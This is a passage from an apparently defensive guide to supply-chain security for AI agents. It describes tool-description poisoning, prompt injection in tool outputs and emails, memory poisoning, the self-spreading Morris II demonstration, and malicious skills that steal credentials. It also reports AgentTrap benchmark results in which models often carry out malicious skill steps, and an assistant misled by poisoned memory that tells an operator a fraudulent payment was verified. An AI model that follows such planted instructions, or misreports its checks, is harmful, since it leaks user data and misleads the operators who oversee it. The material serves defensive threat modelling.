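*A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) organises published attacks on agents around the difference between a fixed supply chain and one that forms at runtime.

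| | Fixed supply chain | Runtime supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| When the system selects a dependency | At build or deployment | While the agent works |
| What the dependencies are | Libraries and program files | Retrieved text, APIs and tools |
| Who supplies them | A vendor the team can identify | Any source the agent consults |
| How they connect | In one direction, from supplier to user | In loops, because an agent's output can become an input |
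| What attackers exploit | Flaws in code | The model's reading of text |

Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Berlin. It searches the web and finds a blog post about a corporate discount available through an API, then downloads and runs the Python library the post recommends. The attacker only had to publish a page that the agent was likely to find, and did not touch the company's code, model or servers. Yang and colleagues call this attacker a "runtime supplier".

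The loops arise because agents write as well as read. If an agent copies a hidden instruction into a shared wiki, another agent may retrieve it and copy it somewhere else. Yang and colleagues cite Morris II, a research demonstration in which an email agent forwarded malicious text to other agents using its ordinary permission to send mail. The attack did not rely on a flaw in the code, so no software patch would have stopped it.

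Yang and colleagues divide the use of a tool into three phases, each with its own attacks:

1. In discovery, the agent turns a request into the name of a specific tool, often by comparing the request with the tools' descriptions. An attacker can write a description that matches common requests better than the genuine tool's does, or register a name that models tend to invent, as with packages.
2. In implementation, the system fetches the tool's code and loads it. Even if the agent chose the right tool, the code may contain a hidden behaviour or install a malicious transitive dependency.
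3. In invocation, the agent calls the tool with particular arguments and credentials. A genuine tool can do harm here if a hidden instruction in an invoice changes the account number in a payment, or if the credentials permit far more than the task needs.

A team needs a check at each phase. A signature on the tool's code, for example, does nothing about a false account number.

The paper reviews other researchers' experiments and adds none of its own. It also describes the runtime supply chain as impossible to list in full, which is true only if the agent can look for new tools. In *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, Velida describes a health-data agent with 12 tools. He defined them all in its code, so adding another requires a new deployment. A company can move its tools back into the fixed supply chain by doing the same. It can't do this with retrieved text, because part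 of the agent's work is reading emails and pages that nobody has seen before.

### Two ways for a tool to cross the boundary

One way a tool can cause harm is through its own actions. A tool server on the company's own machine runs code with whatever permissions it has, while a hosted service receives and processes the agent's data. Giskard (2025) describes a malicious tool server that impersonated Postmark, an email delivery service, and secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message. Koi's *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10* lists this attack among real incidents. If MailBridge did the same, the finance agent's log would show only the intended reminders.

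The other way is for the model to read text that the tool supplies. A tool server sends tool names and descriptions before the agent calls anything, and returns output after each call. All of this enters the model's context, the text that the model processes, and the model can follow instructions that a stranger has written there. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of a GitHub tool server that offers harmless operations such as listing repositories. An attacker plants text that makes the tool's output suggest further steps. The agent treats these steps as part of its workflow and carries them out with its own GitHub credentials, which could expose data or delete a repository.

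The two routes need different defences. A sandbox limits what the tool's code can do but doesn't affect the text the tool returns. Inspecting that text won't reveal that a hosted service keeps copies of the company's email.

A tool can also reach more than its own credentials allow. Suppose the currency tool has no access to the mailbox, but its description contains an instruction to include the latest customer emails with every request. The model reads this description along with those of all the other tools, and if it complies, it will fetch the emails through MailBridge and pass them to the currency tool. When a tool's text enters the context, the team should therefore record its reach as including everything the agent's other tools can do, unless a check prevents the text from triggering those actions.

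### Skills and retrieved pages

A skill can use both routes, because it contains instructions for the model and often scripts for the agent to run. It is harder to screen than a tool's output. An instruction in a currency tool's output is suspicious, but a skill is supposed to give the agent instructions, so a reviewer has to judge whether each step belongs to the task.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that a malicious skill, once installed, has complete control over the agent's identity because nothing separates the skill from the agent's authority. This is fair for an agent that runs with a user's full permissions, but too strong for one whose actions must pass an outside check. Some models also refuse some malicious skills.

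An attacker can usually exploit a retrieved page only through the text route, but almost anybody can write a page. Attackers can also hide instructions in images or sound, where a text-only filter will miss them. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a document collection was enough for attacks on targeted questions to succeed 70% of the time. In another experiment, attackers without access to an agent's memory database inserted malicious records just by sending the agent queries, with an average success rate of 76.8%. These are laboratory results, and success rates depend on the agent and on how the attacker defines success, but they support the earlier advice to treat memory as a crossing even when the company runs the database.

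A team can delete a poisoned page or memory entry, unlike bad training data, but it first has to find every place where the agent saved a copy or a summary.

### OWASP's entry on agentic supply chains

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025. Its supply chain entry, ASI04, covers third-party material that may be malicious, compromised or tampered with in transit. This includes models, datasets, tools, plug-ins, tool servers, other agents, and the registries that list them. OWASP stresses that agents often assemble their capabilities at runtime. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario give an exploit of the GitHub tool server as the example for ASI04.

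Velida quotes the nine controls in the entry, which come to the following:

| Control | What OWASP asks for |
|---|---|
| Provenance and inventory | Signed manifests, prompts and tool definitions; SBOMs, including for AI; curated registries |
| Gatekeeping | Allow lists and pinned versions; scans for lookalike names; automatic rejection of anything unsigned or unverified |
| Containment | Sandboxed containers with strict network or system-call limits; reproducible builds |
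| Prompts and memory | Version control with peer review for prompts and memory schemas; scans for anomalies |
| Messages between agents | Mutual authentication and signed messages; no open registration |
| Continuous validation | Repeated checks of hashes, signatures and SBOMs at runtime; monitoring of behaviour and use of privileges |
| Pinning | Prompts, tools and configuration fixed by content hash; staged rollout; automatic rollback if the hash or behaviour changes |
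| Kill switch | A way to disable a tool, prompt or connection at once in every deployment |
| Zero-trust design | A system that tolerates the failure or exploitation of the model or any agent function |

The list covers both routes across the boundary but does not rank the controls. Pinning by content hash is possible only when the customer has content to hash.

Velida's own agent shows which controls a small project may leave until later. By his count, he has implemented five of the nine controls fully and four partly. The missing pieces include SBOMs, runtime hash checks on prompts and tools, and a separate off switch for each tool. He considers these critical for anyone who loads tools dynamically or uses tool servers.

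### How common malicious skills and tool servers are

Published estimates of the share of malicious skills range from about 0.3% to 17%. Most come from companies that sell security products and count with their own detectors. In early 2026, Koi Security examined ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the personal assistant agent OpenClaw. Unit 42 cites a count that Bitdefender reported in February, and Live in the Future gives ESET's figures. Snyk counted skills with security flaws as well as malicious ones. The table also includes results from Semia, a research project, which *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

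| Who counted | Skills examined | What they found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious | 12% |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first weeks | Malicious payloads | About 17% |
| ESET | Nearly 900,000 since March 2026 | More than 3,000 blocked as malicious | About 0.3% |
| Snyk | About 3,980 | 534 with a critical issue | 13.4% |
| Snyk | The same skills | 1,467 with any security flaw | 36.8% |
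| Semia | 541 labelled by experts | 301 with at least one risk | 55.6% |

The high counts of malicious skills come from one young registry when attackers were flooding it. ESET later scanned a far larger collection, and its figure includes only what its products recognised. Snyk's critical issues include exposed passwords, which may be accidental. Semia's risks include the lack of a human approval step, so the 55.6% reflects careless design more than attacks. None of these figures is the probability that the next skill a team installs will be malicious, since people don't pick skills at random.

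In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Ox Security, another vendor, had studied how malicious components work by analysing 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, tool servers and skills. Among the tool servers that Ox had flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description), and 16% ran code during installation or import. For skills, the figures were 26% and 0%, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. The 22% covers only flagged servers, so it does not show how common hidden instructions are among all tool servers.

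Ox also found a source owner for only 70% of tool servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It reported that 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure and that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Infosecurity Magazine does not make clear which servers these three percentages refer to. The 82% is presumably a share of the malicious servers, since it is implausibly high for all tool servers. If so, most malicious servers had no clean version that a customer could have compared them with.

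### Skills that change after approval

Some attackers publish a harmless skill first and make it malicious later. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, found such a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills under lookalike names and waited while people installed them. They then added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets and send them to the attackers.

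Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills. That figure counts installs, not people or companies, and Zenity could not say how many victims there were. Archived pages show the skills on the registry's trending list on July 11, 2026, and they were still trending when Zenity noticed them on August 1. A team that treated popularity as a sign of safety would have been more likely to choose them.

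Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported. Removing a skill from a registry does not delete the copies on users' machines, so each customer had to find and remove its own copies. A company can do this quickly only if its map shows which agents have which skills.

A skill's behaviour can change even when its files don't. AIR showed this with a test skill that linked to outside content, which changed after the skill was reviewed. A hash of the skill's folder would not have detected the change, because the folder contained the link, not the content. A reviewer should therefore treat every address in a skill as a separate component. The team can copy the linked page into the skill and pin the copy, or block the agent from fetching the page.

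### What agents do with a malicious skill

The AgentTrap benchmark tests whether agents carry out the attacks in malicious skills, which counts of those skills don't show. It has 141 tasks, 91 with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. In each task, a user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a presentation or setting up a tool server, and the agent has a relevant skill installed. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. All tasks ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and simulated network destinations.

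Zhuang and colleagues ran each model with a minimal set of tools, then ran most of the models again inside an agent framework, the software that normally surrounds a model in a product. They counted a task as blocked only if the agent reached the malicious step and then refused, stopped or contained it. The "other" column covers tasks in which the attack never started, the attack left no evidence, or the outcome was unclear. The table leaves out the OpenClaw runs, which the researchers consider unreliable.

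| Model | Setting | Attack succeeded | Blocked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Minimal tools | 55 | 0 | 36 |
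| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |
| GLM 5.1 | Minimal tools | 73 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal tools | 75 | 5 | 11 |

Sonnet blocked far more attacks than any other model, but a third of attacks on it still succeeded when it ran in Claude Code. It reached the malicious step far more often there than with minimal tools, and was not clearly more cautious. Of the tasks in which the attack either succeeded or was blocked, Sonnet blocked 30 of 47 with minimal tools and 56 of 89 in Claude Code, about 63% in both settings. Successful attacks on Haiku rose from 27 with minimal tools to 72 in Claude Code, although 56 of its 91 runs with minimal tools had unclear outcomes. A low number of successful attacks can therefore mean that the agent was not capable enough to reach the malicious step.

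The agents did best against attacks that looked malicious, such as hidden text or an obvious prompt injection, and worst when the malicious step resembled routine setup, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a service. A team should therefore not rely on the model to detect a malicious change to its own settings.

The researchers also tested whether scanners could recognise the malicious skills before an agent ran them. A static analyser from Cisco flagged 26 of the 91, and the best scanner from earlier research flagged 50. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines, flagged none. A language model following the researchers' instructions flagged 80, along with two of the 50 harmless skills. That result may overstate the model's accuracy, because the same team designed the attacks.

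Even a good scanner produces many false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 88% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, roughly as that model did. If 0.3% of 10,000 skills were malicious, which is ESET's rate, it would flag about 26 malicious skills and 399 harmless ones, so only 6% of its warnings would be correct. At Koi's rate of 12%, the share of correct warnings would be 75%. At either rate, someone would still have to review the flagged skills, and the scanner would miss about one malicious skill in eight.

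AgentTrap doesn't measure how often agents encounter malicious skills in practice. Its designers balanced the tasks across 16 types of harm, whereas a few types dominate on ClawHub. They also used GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models under test, to judge cases that depended on interpretation. Developers have since released newer models, and a company should in any case test the combination of model, framework and settings it uses.

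### Approving tools, skills and sources

The most direct control is a list of approved tools, skills and sources, with everything else blocked. The team has to enforce the list in the agent's settings or in a proxy, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Each entry should give the publisher and an exact address or hash. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents look up packages automatically, with no person involved who might notice that a name is one letter off.

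A team can't leave this selection to a marketplace. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* recommends an approved list and advises staff to be cautious of untrusted installers and scripts, even inside official marketplaces. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* notes that npm did not require two-factor login for its top packages until 2022, and argues that the agent ecosystem has none of the controls npm has now. The claim about the agent ecosystem is too strong for tool servers that people install through npm or PyPI, but it is a reasonable warning about newer registries.

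An approved list doesn't stop a manipulated agent from doing harm with an approved tool, as Yang and colleagues point out. It also works poorly for content, because approving a website means approving whatever its users post there. The company can limit the finance agent to a few sources for exchange rates and tax rules, but it can't approve every supplier's email in advance.

### Pinning and renewed approval

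For tools and skills on the list, the team can pin what it reviewed. It stores a hash of each skill's folder and of each tool's full definition (the name, description and parameters that a server sends). The agent's software compares the hash every time it receives a definition. If anything has changed, it disables the tool until a person approves the new text. This would have caught the altered skills on skills.sh, provided the team had installed the harmless version first.

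As with libraries and models, pinning doesn't help if the component was malicious from the start. Ox's 82% suggests that this is the more common case among tool servers, so a check for changes can't replace a careful first review. If a publisher makes harmless changes to its descriptions every week, the reviewer will soon start approving them without reading them. Showing the reviewer only the changed words and accepting updates on a schedule both help.

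Pinning doesn't work for a service that the publisher hosts. Pinning requires a file that the customer can hash, and the customer must be able to refuse a different one. With a hosted tool, the customer has no copy of the code or the data behind it. It can pin the tool definition, but the publisher can change the code between two calls without changing the definition. A version number in the reply doesn't solve this, because the publisher's software supplies it. The service could also behave correctly for a tester but not for other customers.

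MailBridge has this problem because it relies on Northpost's hosted mail service. If Northpost offers a version that customers can run themselves, the company could pin that, although it would then be responsible for updates. Otherwise, it can ask for a contract term requiring notice of changes to the service, and regularly send test messages to addresses that it controls. These tests might reveal a changed attachment or an added visible recipient, but not a copy that the service secretly keeps. The company therefore has to decide what it can risk sending to Northpost, assuming that the service may change at any time.

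### Separate credentials for each tool

If every tool server has its own credentials, with only the permissions it needs, an attacker who controls one server cannot use the others' access. The currency tool needs no credentials from the company. Separate credentials also let the company switch off one tool without stopping the agent, as OWASP's kill switch requires.

This control works on the tool's code but not on its text. The model can read data through one tool and send it through another, and both calls will carry valid credentials. An agent that can search the inbox and open any web address can leak email even if each permission is as narrow as possible. The team therefore has to look at combinations of tools. The danger is greatest when a session combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these greatly reduces what a hidden instruction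 can achieve.

### Treating output as data

A tool's output should inform the agent's work without directing it. Ordinary software can enforce this for simple values such as an exchange rate, but the model often has to read free text itself.

Yang and colleagues propose that the runtime mark outside text as tainted and block any action with lasting effects that derives from it, unless some process has cleaned the text or a person has approved the action. They acknowledge that a model can lose the mark when it paraphrases the text. A cruder rule avoids this problem by treating everything the model proposes in a session as tainted once any outside text has entered the context. This rule is easy to enforce, but the finance agent reads suppliers' emails all day, so nearly all its sessions would be tainted. The company could have one session read the emails and fill in a fixed form, and a separate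 session act on the form without seeing the emails. Free-text fields, such as the supplier's name, would still need care.

Another proposal is to have a second model inspect each action. Yang and colleagues object that existing systems give the second model the same tainted text, which may mislead it too. Yet their own architecture includes a supervisor model that examines the proposed call, its arguments and the history of the prompt. They describe the supervisor as isolated, but if that history contains the attacker's text, their objection seems to apply to it too. A second model may catch some attacks, but it is better used as an extra check than as the only one.

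### Confirmation before consequential actions

Finally, a person can approve actions that would be harmful or hard to reverse, such as paying a new account, deleting records, sending files outside the company or installing a skill. This check doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also covers hosted services that change without notice. Changes to the agent's own configuration should also need approval because AgentTrap's agents handled them so badly.

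If the finance agent asks for approval 80 times a day and 79 requests are routine, the reviewer is likely to approve the other one without looking closely. The company should require confirmation for only a few actions and use fixed limits for the rest, such as allowing payments to known accounts up to a certain amount.

The request for approval can also be misleading. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an assistant influenced by a poisoned memory entry reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the finance operator approves the fraudulent payment. The confirmation screen should therefore not rely on the model's explanation. Ordinary software should take the recipient, account number and amount directly from the proposed call, show them next to the company's supplier records and highlight any differences.

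## Threat modelling once the boundary is drawn

Pinning, isolation, spending limits and human approval all take time, and few teams can apply all of them to every component. A threat model helps a team decide where it needs each one. The model describes how the system works, how someone could attack it, and what the team will do about each attack. Once a team has decided which components are inside the trust boundary and which are outside, it knows where those attacks could start.

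An imaginary online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order and the shop's refund policy, requests a refund if one is due, and replies to the customer.

### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

A data-flow diagram shows a system's main components, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Microsoft recommends labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it. Designers often draw trust boundaries as dashed red lines, so any arrow that passes through one represents data crossing a trust boundary.

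An agent's diagram also needs to show where the system assembles the prompt. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats this step as its own security boundary, because trust assumptions build up as the system retrieves, transforms and reuses text. In the refund agent, the customer's email, the order record and the refund policy come from three sources and end up in one prompt. If the diagram runs all three arrows into a single box, it won't show where the customer's untrusted text joins the shop's instructions.

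STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat. According to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s. A team goes through the diagram and asks whether each kind of threat could affect each element. For the refund agent's email tool server, which another company makes, the questions might be these:

| Kind of threat | Question about an ordinary call | Question about a new version |
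|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (a false identity) | Can each side verify who the other is? | Did the genuine publisher release it? |
| Tampering (an unauthorised change to data) | Could someone alter the message on the way? | Is it the same file that the team reviewed? |
| Repudiation (doing something and then denying it) | Can the shop show which messages the agent sent? | Is there a record of who approved it? |
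| Information disclosure (a leak) | Who else receives the message? | Does it contact any new addresses? |
| Denial of service (a crash or overload) | What happens to refunds if the server stops? | Can the team return to the old version? |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised rights) | Could an email make the agent do something its sender may not do? | Can it reach any credentials that it doesn't need? |

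Microsoft considers STRIDE useful for beginners, who might otherwise miss a whole category of threat, but warns that it can miss design flaws that a team would find by thinking like an attacker. Bishop Fox adds that agents don't keep to the fixed roles that STRIDE assumes. The refund agent serves customers, uses the refund service, and carries text from emails into the shop's records. The team should ask the six questions about each of these roles. Otherwise it may check who can email the agent but not what the agent can request from the refund service.

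### What the boundary changes

Whoever controls a component can act from wherever that component runs, so a supply chain attacker may already be inside the system, whereas many threat models start with an attacker who is trying to get in. Each outside component is therefore a position that an attacker may hold, and the team can use its map of the system to list possible attackers.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agentic systems, distinguishes five classes of attacker: an outsider who can only send prompts or links, someone who controls content that the agent reads, someone who compromises a component, an insider, and someone who has taken over a service that the agent uses. For the refund agent, the people who can alter a component include the maintainers of its framework library and the author of its skill. Even if they are all honest, the threat model should include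 an attacker with their access, because an intruder could steal a maintainer's password.

The boundary also determines where to put controls. A control works best at a crossing, in a place the untrusted side can't change. Suppose the shop wants to limit refunds to €200. If the shop's code enforces the limit inside the agent's process, a malicious library in that process can alter the limit in memory. The library can't do this if the refund service enforces the limit on its own server.

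Each update crosses the system boundary again, even when the component's name and connections stay the same. Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, report that postmark-mcp, a server that impersonated Postmark, behaved correctly for 15 releases before a single added line of code began copying emails to the attacker. The server reached hundreds of organisations before it was removed. A team that had reviewed the first release and drawn only the arrow for outgoing email would have had no reason to review later ones. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from each publisher to the place where new versions enter the system.

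The team then has to follow the effects of an attack past the component where it started. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, point out that an attack can enter at one boundary, compromise data somewhere else, and do its harm in a third place. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, divide this path into six stages:

1. The attacker inserts malicious content into a web page, tool description, skill or other component.
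2. The agent finds or selects the content.
3. The model takes it as an instruction, as evidence or as coming from someone with authority.
4. The agent acts on it, for example by calling a tool.
5. The effect persists in memory or spreads to other agents.
6. The team detects the attack, contains it and recovers.

Malicious text may enter the system weeks before an agent acts on it. A customer could email the shop in March, falsely claiming that the shop has agreed to refund all late deliveries. The refund agent saves the claim in a note, and in May it uses the note to grant someone else a refund. The logs for May contain no suspicious email. To find this path in advance, the team has to trace the claim from the email to the note, and from the note to every later prompt that could include it.

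Malicious text can also spread to other agents, as it did in the Morris II demonstration. Lotfi and Karim report that A2A, a widely used protocol from Google for communicating between agents, doesn't carry the original requester's identity when one agent passes a task to another. If a chat agent forwards a refund request that way, the refund agent can tell which agent called it but not which customer asked. The diagram should show the customer as well as the chat agent, so the team notices that it has to pass on the customer's identity itself.

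Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each permitted. Lotfi and Karim give the example of a clinical agent that speeds up several hospital discharges, each for a good reason, and so breaks a rule about total observation time. Similarly, a check on each refund would allow a hundred small ones, so the team also needs a limit on the total.

### The exposure matrix

STRIDE helps a team identify what could go wrong, but not what an attacker needs first. Ciancaglini and colleagues add an exposure matrix that maps each attack to the conditions it requires. An external actor can carry out some attacks directly, while others require control of a specific component, any component in a given layer, or another layer. The researchers use these conditions to identify which boundaries matter most for preventing each attack.

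The same conditions fit the refund agent as follows:

| What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Only to be an external actor | A customer hides an instruction in an email |
| Control of a specific component | The publisher of the model that searches the shop's documents makes it return the wrong policy |
| Control of any component in a layer | All the tools share one process, so whoever controls any of them can copy the refund token |
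| Control of another layer | An intruder in the cloud platform, which is in the system layer, changes the agent's stored notes in the data layer |

A supplier can gain control of a component as soon as a customer installs its product and accepts its updates. For a third-party component, the team should treat the supplier, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems, as able to control it. If anyone can contribute to the component, as with some public datasets, an external actor may be able to control it too.

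The matrix also helps compare designs. If the shop moves each tool into its own process, an attacker can no longer get the refund token through just any tool. They have to control one of the components that can still read it, and there are fewer of these than before.

Ciancaglini and colleagues observe that attacks on the orchestration layer require detailed knowledge of the specific system, whereas attacks on tools may reach a wider, less targeted group of victims. A malicious release of an email tool server goes to every customer that accepts updates, including shops the attacker has never heard of. Being an unlikely target is therefore a poor reason to leave a supply chain threat out of the model.

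### Two accounts of the trust boundaries

Published lists of trust boundaries can help a team find crossings it has missed. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers and draws seven boundaries. These separate the user from the agent, outside content from the agent, planning from execution, the agent from its tools, the running software from its host computer, memory from future sessions, and the supply chain from the organisation.

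Dehghantanha begins with the trusted computing base, a long-established term for the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system's security. The two accounts differ most on the organisation's own documents.

| Part of the system | Chen and colleagues | Dehghantanha |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and system prompt | No boundary of their own | Inside the trusted computing base |
| The model's output | Crosses from planning to execution | Untrusted until validated |
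| Web pages and emails | Cross from outside content to the agent | Outside, and hostile by default |
| Tools | One boundary with the agent; the software that runs them has another with the host | Their output is outside; the sandbox that runs them is inside |
| The organisation's own document store | Its contents cross a boundary when a later session reads them | Inside, along with the process that indexes the documents |
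| New skills, plugins and tool servers | Cross from the supply chain to the organisation | A route for attack, with its own class of attacker |

Dehghantanha includes the model's weights in the trusted computing base and also calls the model an untrusted code generator. These positions are compatible. An attacker who altered the weights could affect everything the agent does, so the organisation has to protect them. Even an unaltered model can follow an instruction in an email, so the organisation also has to check its output. Chen and colleagues also recommend checking output, by treating a model's plan as a proposal that ordinary software checks before it is carried out.

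The disagreement about the document store is harder to resolve. Dehghantanha contrasts hostile outside content with vetted collections that only authorised people can access. That is reasonable for a set of policies that only the legal department can edit, but the refund agent's store also contains notes based on customers' emails. The shop controls that database but hasn't vetted every sentence in it. Dehghantanha discusses attacks in which an agent saves a malicious instruction to its own memory, but someone who reads only the list of trusted components could conclude that anything in the shop's store is safe to use. Chen and colleagues' boundary is better for a store that an agent writes to.

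Dehghantanha also treats the compromise of closed model providers as an external risk and leaves it out of scope. An organisation that uses a hosted model should include this risk in its threat model, because the organisation can limit what the agent does with the provider's answers even if it can't prevent the compromise.

Research covers these boundaries unevenly. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 dealt with outside content reaching the agent and only two with the supply chain boundary, both from general software engineering. Of the 12 defence systems they compared, 11 at least partly controlled tool use, one addressed the provenance of components, and none protected the integrity of memory. A team that builds its threat list from published attacks will therefore find much more about malicious web pages than about updates.

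### A refund agent with twelve components

The shop's support team runs the refund agent. A framework library provides the loop that passes text between the hosted model and the tools. A downloaded embedding model turns text into lists of numbers so the system can find passages with similar meanings. The document store contains the shop's refund policy, a public dataset of questions and answers about consumer rights, and a note the agent writes after each case. A skill from a public registry contains instructions for calculating partial refunds and a short script. The payments team runs the order database and the refund service.

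The system uses five credentials: a key for the hosted model, a login for the order database, a token for the refund service, a token for the support mailbox, and a storage key for the document store and log store.

The default placement rule, with reviewed and pinned copies admitted, gives the following result:

| Component | System boundary | Trust boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own orchestration code | Inside | Inside | A second person approves each change |
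| Framework library | Inside | Reviewed copy inside, new versions outside | The build accepts only the reviewed hash |
| Hosted model | Outside | Outside | The provider can change it between calls |
| Downloaded embedding model | Inside | Reviewed copy inside, new versions outside | The shop stores its own copy |
| Public dataset | Saved copy inside | Outside | Strangers wrote the text |
| Document store | Inside | Software inside, contents depend on their source | It holds text from customers and the dataset |
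| Order database | Outside | Outside | Another team runs it, and customers write the delivery notes |
| Refund service | Outside | Outside | Another team can change it |
| Email tool server | Inside | Outside | It runs on the shop's servers but fetches its tool descriptions from the vendor |
| Skill | Inside | Reviewed copy inside, new versions outside | The shop pins the whole folder |
| Log store | Inside | Software inside, contents outside | The logs contain customers' text |
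| Cloud platform | Outside | Outside | The provider controls the computers |

Seven of the twelve components fall inside one boundary and outside the other, at least for some versions or contents. The payments team should make its own assessment, treating the refund agent as an outside caller to the refund service, because the team doesn't approve changes to the agent.

Next, the team draws the boundary crossings and decides what to check at each one. The drawing also includes another team's reporting agent, which reads the logs every week to summarise complaints, because the refund agent's data reaches it.

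| Crossing | What passes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to prompt, through the email server | The text of the email | Label it as outside text |
| Email server to agent, at each start | Tool descriptions | Compare their hash with the approved one |
| Order database to prompt | Order details and delivery notes | Leave out the notes |
| Document store to prompt | Policy, dataset passages, earlier notes | Label each passage with its source |
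| Agent to hosted model | The finished prompt | Remove card numbers and other details the model doesn't need |
| Hosted model to orchestration code | Proposed tool calls | Allow only listed actions, and replies only to the customer in the case |
| Agent to refund service | A refund request | The refund service checks the order's age, the price paid, the original payment method and the daily cap |
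| Agent to document store | A note about the case | Use a fixed form and keep the source label |
| Agent to log store, then to the reporting agent | Records that include customers' text | Allow additions only, and keep the source label |
| Publishers to the build | New versions of third-party components | A person reviews them before the team records the new hash |

The team can now write down the threats. Microsoft recommends that each entry name the attacker, any preconditions, what the attacker does and the consequences. The table adds the STRIDE category and the control.

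| Attacker's position | Precondition | Action | Consequence | Category | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The agent reads the email | Hides an instruction to refund an old order | A refund that isn't due | Elevation of privilege | The refund service's own rules |
| Maintainer of the framework library | A malicious version passes review | Requests refunds for accomplices, who keep the goods | A loss on every refund | Spoofing | A daily cap in the refund service |
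| Vendor of the email server | A malicious version passes review | Copies every message to another address | A leak of customers' details | Information disclosure | Connections only to the shop's mail provider and the vendor's description server |
| Provider of the hosted model | None | Returns tool calls that the prompt doesn't justify | Wrong refunds or emails | Tampering | The check on proposed calls |
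| Contributor to the dataset | The passage is in the saved copy | States a false refund rule | Wrong advice to customers | Tampering | Only the shop's own policy can support a decision |
| Author of the skill | The agent runs the script | Deletes log entries | Nobody can show who requested a refund | Repudiation | No storage key for the script; a log store that accepts only additions |
| Vendor of the email server | The server needs the vendor's descriptions to start | Stops supplying them | Refund requests pile up | Denial of service | Staff answer from the mailbox |
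| Intruder at the cloud provider | Access to the host computer | Reads the agent's memory | The theft of all five credentials | Information disclosure | Short-lived credentials; a named person accepts the remaining risk |

The email server's vendor could still get around the control in the third row by having the server send copies of messages to the vendor's address. The shop could prevent this by storing the approved descriptions itself and blocking that address. Writing the control next to the attack makes gaps like this easier to notice.

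Microsoft's guidance on AI systems advises against ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood, because this makes a severe but unlikely threat look unimportant. It recommends setting priority by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare events and automatic controls for frequent ones. Its argument is that an event that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service. This doesn't apply to a shop that receives 500 emails a day, where such an event would occur by chance about once every five and a half years. But an attacker who finds the rare input can send it on purpose as often as necessary, so the shop still has reason to rank threats by impact.

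### One shared process or several

The shop could run most of the system in one process, with all five credentials in its environment variables. The orchestration code would load the framework library, the embedding model, the email server's package and the skill's script into that process. Each component could then use the credentials simply by running under an account that has them, which Chen and colleagues call ambient authority.

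Alternatively, the shop could run the email server, the embedding model and the skill's script in separate containers. The email server would have only the mailbox token, and the embedding model and the script would have no credentials. The orchestration code and the framework library would stay together and keep the other four credentials, which they need. The table shows how many of the five credentials an attacker could copy in each design.

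| Component the attacker controls | Shared process | Isolated | What the attacker could still do in the isolated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework library | 5 | 4 | Request refunds, read orders, and ask the email server to send messages |
| Email tool server | 5 | 1 | Read and send email, and return text to the model |
| Embedding model, if its file can run code | 5 | 0 | Choose which passages the search returns |
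| Skill's script | 5 | 0 | Return a wrong amount |
| Hosted model | 1 | 1 | Propose any tool call |
| Cloud platform | 5 | 5 | Read or change anything in the system |

A compromised email server can reach all five credentials when it runs in the shared process, but only one when it is isolated. Across the first four components, isolation reduces the number of ways to copy a credential from 20 to 5.

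In the shared process, any of those four components could copy the refund token, but in the isolated design only the framework library could. If, for illustration, each component had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, isolation would reduce the chance that an attacker could take the token through one of them from 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴) to 1%.

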